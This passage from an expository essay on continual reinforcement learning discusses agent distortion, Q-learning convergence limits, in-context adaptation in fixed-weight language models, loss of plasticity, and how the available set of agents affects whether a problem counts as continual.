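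Distortion can also be zero while an agent is still learning. Abel and colleagues prove that, in an MDP, any bounded agent that always keeps its latest observation has zero distortion from the first step. Such an agent using Q-learning may still have a poor Q-table, but the table is part of its agent state, so whenever the whole agent state and the environment state are the same as before, the agent's expected future performance is also the same.

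The definitions are still useful. For example, a positive distortion shows that the agent's memory leaves out something that affects its future reward. The definitions also reveal a difficulty for classical convergence. The Q-learning theorem requires step sizes that keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, but a machine with finitely many states has a smallest positive step size. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version of Q-learning can converge in the sense that Watkins and Dayan proved.

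### Models that adapt within their context

Whether a large language model with fixed weights has stopped learning depends in the same way on what counts as learning. If the basis contains one agent for each setting of the weights, the model is one of them and has stopped learning. But if it contains only agents that ignore what happens during the session, a model that changes its behaviour after reading a user's corrections is still searching. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* mentions in-context learning only as a subject for future work.

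A fixed rule that sees the last 100 values can predict the repeating signal perfectly. If those values include both ones and zeros, the position of the switch shows how long the current run has lasted. If they are all the same, the signal is about to switch. With only the last ten values, the best fixed rule loses about 0.0099 per step, only slightly less than the 0.01 lost by repeating the last value.

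A more general rule could handle a signal whose runs changed from 100 to 150 steps by measuring the last complete run in its context and predicting that the current run will be equally long. Its predictions would be wrong around the first late switch and then correct again, although the rule would stay the same. This is learning in the everyday sense, because the agent uses experience to discover a fact that its designer didn't supply. It requires a context long enough to include a complete run and a rule that measures its length.

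An agent whose actions depend only on its last $k$ observations is also a bounded agent. Abel and colleagues show that its limiting size is at most $|\mathcal{O}|^k$, where $|\mathcal{O}|$ is the number of possible observations. For a model that reads 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 100,000, this bound is $10^{5000}$. A model with fixed weights can therefore have an enormous range of behaviour, but adaptation that depends on the context ends when the session ends or the relevant text no longer fits in the context.

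With external memory, a model can save notes and read them in later sessions, so what it learned from one user can affect its behaviour months later, although its weights stay the same. But a larger store takes more computation to search, as *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes, so a limit on computation still restricts how much of its memory the agent can use.

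The practical question is therefore whether a model adapts better through its context and notes or through changes to its weights, as in deployed systems such as Cursor's. One could compare the two methods with equal memory and computation on tasks that last for months. Changing the weights might work better for skills on which much else depends, as in Javed's example of relearning to walk.

### The need to keep learning and the ability to do so

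Behdin and colleagues distinguish problems in which endless learning is useful from the difficulties that algorithms have in learning endlessly. One difficulty is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. An agent with little memory doesn't necessarily lose plasticity. The tracker with step size 0.1 stores only one number, but it responds to the millionth switch as quickly as to the second.

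An agent can lose its ability to learn in an environment where it doesn't need to keep learning, as the simulated ant does in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. As with the Continuing Swimmer, an agent that stopped learning at the right moment would have done better. Continual backprop and weight clipping can make continued training less harmful, but this doesn't show that the best agent for walking under constant friction would keep learning.

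Where conditions do change, the same weakness makes an agent fall behind. Companies often get around it by training a new network from scratch. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that does this at the end of each month, using the previous twelve months of electricity prices. Each new network starts with its ability to learn intact. But the system has to process each month of data in twelve separate training runs, and no network can learn anything that requires more than a year of data.

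The monograph also cites evidence that larger networks forget less and keep more of their plasticity. In the two-season example, a larger network also needs to relearn less. Greater capacity can therefore make an agent better at continued learning while reducing how much the agent gains from it.

Behdin and colleagues hold that whether a problem calls for endless learning depends on the environment, not on how hard it is to build a good learner. The formal definition they rely on doesn't fully support this, because it depends on which agents are best within the available set $\Lambda$. Suppose engineers have only two agents for a slowly changing environment. One is a network that keeps learning and earns a reward of 1 per step for a year, then loses its plasticity and earns 0.2 per step from then on. The other is a frozen copy that earns 0.5 per step throughout. The frozen copy has the higher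 long-run average, so with a basis of frozen networks this isn't a continual reinforcement-learning problem. If someone then finds a way to preserve the first network's plasticity, so that it keeps earning 1 per step, the problem becomes a continual one even though the environment hasn't changed.
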